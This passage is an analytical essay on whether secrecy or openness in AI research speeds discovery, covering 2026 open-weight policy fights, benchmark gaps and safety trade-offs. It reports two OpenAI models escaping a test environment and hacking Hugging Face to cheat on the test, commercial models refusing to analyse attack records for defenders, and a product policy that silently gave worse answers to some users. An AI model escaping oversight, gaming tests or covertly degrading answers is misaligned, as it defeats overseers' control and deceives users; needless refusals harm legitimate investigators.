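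Aschenbrenner's historical example also supports the case for openness. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. He reluctantly agreed not to publish. A few months later Walther Bothe, working in Germany, measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The error survived because nobody could compare measurements, which is the harm that Hugging Face attributes to closed models. Aschenbrenner counts it as a benefit because it hurt the enemy. The Manhattan Project's secrecy also failed to stop Soviet spies at Los Alamos, who helped Moscow build its own bomb sooner, as Hetzner notes.

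### Speed against leakage

A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose security slows a country's research by a share *s*, and a share *L* of its advances still reaches the rival. The country's exclusive lead, meaning the advances it has and the rival lacks, is (1 − *s*)(1 − *L*), where 1 stands for everything the country would have discovered at full speed. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured either share.

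| Situation | Slowdown (*s*) | Share leaked (*L*) | Exclusive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added security, everything leaks | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Light burden, perfect security | 10% | 0% | 0.9 |
| No added security, half leaks | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Heavy burden, imperfect security | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Light burden, weak security | 10% | 40% | 0.54 |

Aschenbrenner is in effect comparing the first two rows. If everything leaks today, any security that stops some of the leakage is worthwhile, however much it slows research, short of halting it. Harris and Harris make a similar assumption when they write that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures the laboratories. If only half leaks today, whether security is worthwhile depends on how much it slows research. Cutting leakage from 50% to 20% is worthwhile if it slows research by less than 37.5%, but if security cuts leakage only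 to 45%, even a 10% slowdown is too much.

Aschenbrenner would reject the fourth row, because he expects a much smaller slowdown. Horowitz would reject the second, because he does not believe any laboratory can bring leakage close to zero. The formula is biased towards security because it treats all leakage as something guards might stop, although part of what a rival learns comes from its own research.

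The formula also leaves out most of what open-science advocates care about. They value total discovery, whoever makes it, but a laboratory that publishes everything has an *L* of 100% and scores zero, even if a hundred universities improve on its methods. If publishing brought the laboratory enough useful ideas from outsiders, its research could go faster than it would in secret. The formula doesn't include the loss of those ideas under secrecy, because *s* measures only the friction of security. These objections will do little to persuade someone who thinks a superintelligent rival would end the contest for good, but someone who expects AI to spread gradually through medicine, industry and science has little reason to make the exclusive lead the main goal.

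### Programmes in the open

Chessen and Martell (2025) hold the second view in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, a direct reply to the commission. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They want a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of US output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, but the Manhattan Project had a single intended use, while AI has thousands. Chessen and Martell expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain the most, and think secret, centralised development would destroy the public trust that wide use requires.

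They also predicted that trying to lock up knowledge about AGI would probably fail and hold back American progress. They cited how fast AI spread around the world after 2017. But Google published the Transformer that year, so that spread shows how quickly open knowledge travels and is weak evidence of how long a guarded method would stay secret. They did not oppose all security, and expected the most expensive models to become national assets that need protection from theft. Kuiken had cited Apollo too, so they and the commission may disagree less about contracts than about secrecy, which the recommendation does not mention.

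US nuclear law already imposes a stricter kind of secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Andreessen has said that officials described the classification of physics to him as a precedent for AI, but this is his own account, and it does not establish that anyone drafted such a rule. If the same rule applied to AI, a graduate student who independently found a restricted training method could break the law by publishing it. Aschenbrenner's security measures apply to people who work on AGI in the laboratories, and the commission's recommendation restricts nobody's publications. Andreessen's remark about maths is a fair objection to a born-secret rule, because the methods that train a dangerous model also train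 harmless ones.

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger replied to Aschenbrenner by name in *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever*. He believes that superintelligence could destroy humanity and that the safest number of superintelligences is zero, but he thinks economic and national rivalry make zero unattainable. He considers one the most dangerous number, and he thinks a secret national project leads to that outcome. If that system designed a swarm of billions of tiny drones and nobody could control it, people would need other superintelligences to stop it. If each of the others had a 10% chance of succeeding, it would take 22 of them to give a 90% chance that at least one did. He therefore wants many superintelligences, with research, data and systems open to everyone.

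The arithmetic is correct if the systems succeed or fail independently, but systems that share published methods and data may well share weaknesses. More systems also mean more possible attackers. If each of the 22 had a 5% chance of launching such a swarm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 68%. Wenger concedes he cannot rule out a destructive war between them, though he expects competition for resources to limit what any one could do. His case for openness is about survival and the balance of power, so it does not depend on whether secrecy slows science.

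## The 2026 dispute over open weights and the pace of discovery

Two years after NTIA advised against restricting open weights, US officials were considering restrictions again, this time because of China. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched top American models in several areas. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. China's commerce ministry denied this and said distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET.

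In 2025, officials had already considered a security advisory to discourage the use of Chinese models, liability for American companies that hosted them, supply-chain rules, and putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these measures, and that Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* also lists proposals for an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions and a ban on government use.

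These measures targeted Chinese models, but the best open-weight models were Chinese, so American academics would have lost access to them too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that this would be a "big problem for doing research".

The administration then backed away. Its August framework for testing new models relies on companies to submit closed models voluntarily. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework expressly leaves released open models alone. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation.

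### The letter and Anthropic's reply

NVIDIA and 24 other organisations, including Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24. EleutherAI, OpenAI, Google and Amazon also signed later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2 and noted that Anthropic had not signed.

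The signatories mostly made commercial arguments, saying that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Their shorter scientific argument was that more researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" without naming any proposal. The letter therefore directly addresses the talk of restricting weights, but not Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the labs.

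They also defended distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and wanted specific laws against unlawful extraction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House took a similar position, accepting small-scale or authorised distillation but regarding industrial-scale copying through fake accounts or breaches of a company's terms as theft. Distillation makes it harder to keep a model closed, because rivals can train their own models on the answers a laboratory sells.

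Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days after the letter in *Our position on open-weights models*, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop an authoritarian government from building powerful AI, or criminals from downloading it. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about competition and targeted laws on distillation. But he doubted that wide access would favour defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years.

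If a closed model fails such a test, its developer can add filters and watch for misuse. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so the same test could amount to a ban on the most capable open releases. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* pointed out that Amodei praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei also mentioned research on making open weights safer. Moonshot tried something similar in October, when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

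### What researchers want beyond the weights

Three weeks before the letter, Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if a few companies let them. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which later signed the letter. He cited an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Hugging Face had warned NTIA about this kind of hidden processing.

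Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he did not want unconditional openness. He proposed that governments, philanthropists and companies fund a research commons with frontier-scale computing. He also argued that safety comes from correcting errors in the open, as in medicine and aviation. But aircraft makers keep many of their designs private and still have to report accidents, so the comparison is a better argument for disclosing failures than for releasing weights.

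Horowitz joined the dispute on July 26. According to a16z's summary of the episode, he explained why open source is critical to security, innovation and competition. His firm had made a fuller case in April, before Kimi K3 appeared. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that researchers rely on open tools to reproduce results, and that early talk of regulation had probably pushed some American developers towards closed models and helped China take the lead. The second claim is a guess about motives, since a company that sells access to its model has a good commercial reason to keep the weights private whatever regulators do.

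James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the letter asked for too little. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he called downloadable weights "open distribution", because a user can run the model but cannot see how its developer built it. He wanted fully open models, though he would accept an auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself. Without the data or such an account, researchers cannot study how training data shape a model's cultural assumptions. He faulted American and Chinese laboratories equally, and thought universities should build leading models.

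Open models are difficult to fund. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called them a lifeline for academic research, including his own at Cornell, but pointed out that volunteers can donate code but not the chips and electricity for training. If open models do rely on distillation, closed companies are paying for part of their development. Artzi, who also works for Google DeepMind, accused every side of self-interest. NVIDIA, for example, benefits when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips.

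### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, and only then learned that its own models were responsible. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some of its training for that period.

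Delangue cited the attack as a reason to favour open weights. American commercial models had refused to analyse the records of the attack because their filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. His staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept exposed passwords in-house. "We defended ourselves with an open model," he said, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. This is good evidence that local weights can help in an emergency. A closed company could give defenders a less restricted model, but it would have to vet them before the attack, and they would still have to send it their secrets. However, attackers can use GLM 5.2 just as freely as defenders can.

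The incident can also support the case for closed models. Artzi noted that Hugging Face had a liable company to turn to, and Hugging Face asked that company, OpenAI, for $100 million of computing. The victim of an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model would have nobody to ask. OpenAI could also tighten its monitoring of its own agents afterwards, but no developer can monitor copies on other people's computers.

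Other AI executives pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened, and the company promised a technical report after its review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out in August. Delangue wants the law to require disclosure of any cyberattack by an AI agent, including the steps that led to it. Such a law would address one of the strongest complaints about secrecy, that outsiders cannot learn from a laboratory's failures, and OpenAI could comply without publishing its weights or training methods.

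### Silos and the three-month gap

On August 3, Delangue told CNBC that Chinese developers collaborate openly while US laboratories are "building in silos", Quartz reported. He said he wouldn't be surprised if China began to lead at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

Open-weight models still trailed closed ones in December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by taking an open model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

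Delangue was closer than those figures suggest. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Delangue's forecast also has another year to run. But the gap is probably longer than three months. Raschka acknowledged that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass.

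Even a small gap would not show that sharing explains China's progress. Delangue's company reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over a year, but downloads measure popularity. Distillation could also keep Chinese laboratories close to the frontier, and it doesn't require them to share anything with each other. State support, which Artzi thought likely but hard to measure, could also keep them close. The Chinese companies don't share everything, either. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro with a launch post instead of a technical report and held back the weights for nearly two weeks. Testing Delangue's explanation would require tracing particular advances from one Chinese laboratory to another and showing that American laboratories lacked them or had to rediscover them.

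### Whether closure has slowed discovery

Available estimates suggest that progress sped up as the laboratories stopped publishing, rather than slowing as one might expect if secrecy badly hampered research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the field's most open years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year.

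The two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier study measured how well models predict text, while the later one combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Training a model to reason step by step may barely improve its prediction of ordinary text but can greatly raise its benchmark scores. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in measure.

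Secrecy also makes the newer kind of estimate less reliable. An analyst has to know how much computing power a company used to train a model to work out how efficiently it was trained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists a training compute figure for the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none for the closed GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it marks its entry for GPT-5 as speculative.

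Neither study shows what would have happened if the laboratories had kept publishing. The laboratories hired more researchers and bought far more chips over the same years, which could have hidden a large loss from secrecy. Suppose open publication would have produced eightfold gains each year instead of sixfold. After three years, the open field would have been 512 times as efficient as at the start and the closed one 216 times, so secrecy would have prevented more than half of the possible improvement while progress still looked faster than before. Open publication could also have slowed progress, because companies might have spent less on research if competitors could copy the results at once. And since methods leak through departing staff and spies, even the recent figures do not come from a fully closed field.

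### Checking a proof and repeating the search

The harm from secrecy is easier to see in mathematics, because anyone with the expertise can check a proof without the model that found it. In 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model refuted two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified the proof and strengthened its result. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

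Keeping the models private did not prevent anyone from verifying these results, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams could build on one of them. But without the models, outsiders cannot rerun the search to learn how often it failed or how much human guidance it needed. Open weights would let a mathematician test the same approach on another problem without having to ask the company. To find out whether the training data already contained the main ideas, she would need access to that data as well.

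In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. OpenAI could fix this with better citations and still keep its model private. But the complaint supports Landay's point that closed laboratories depend on published science, and poor credit weakens one of the main rewards scientists get for publishing.

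Proofs are an unusually favourable case for closed research because outsiders can check the argument themselves. If a company announces that a new training method halves its costs, or that a model will not deceive its users, outsiders have no short argument to check. The evidence is in the experiments, and reproducing them may require the weights, the data and a great deal of computing.

### Safety research and misuse

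Open weights also appeal to safety researchers, who can retrain an open model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings without a company's permission. The 2025 forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs these benefits against the danger that a model could help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so an extra 0.1% annual chance of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The essay's higher estimate assumes a somewhat larger chance or deadlier outbreaks.

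The essay nonetheless concludes that release would probably do more good than harm, because outside research and greater public awareness could reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, which it puts at roughly 30%. It does not recommend campaigning for release, because it considers the deaths more likely than the benefits. Its conclusion would change once models could speed up AI research by perhaps 50%. It also concedes that the benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

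One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the full weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models for research and keep the most dangerous ones closed. The essay's author replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter model and would move to bigger ones. The question of model size matters for the scientific case too, because the large open models Hugging Face had asked for are also the most useful to an attacker.

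The danger is already real for software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The signatories of the July letter had cited open-source software as proof that transparency can be safer than obscurity, but publishing a fix early was safer when few people could turn it into an attack.

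Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, remains neutral on open weights. He put closed models' lead at about six months, which he thinks would give people time to prepare for dangerous open models, and he expects governments to react after the first serious misuse. He admits that bioterrorism might come without such a warning, because attempts are rare and AI improves quickly. A shorter lead lets scientists study open models closer to those the public uses, but leaves less time to prepare before models with the same abilities are openly released and can't be recalled.
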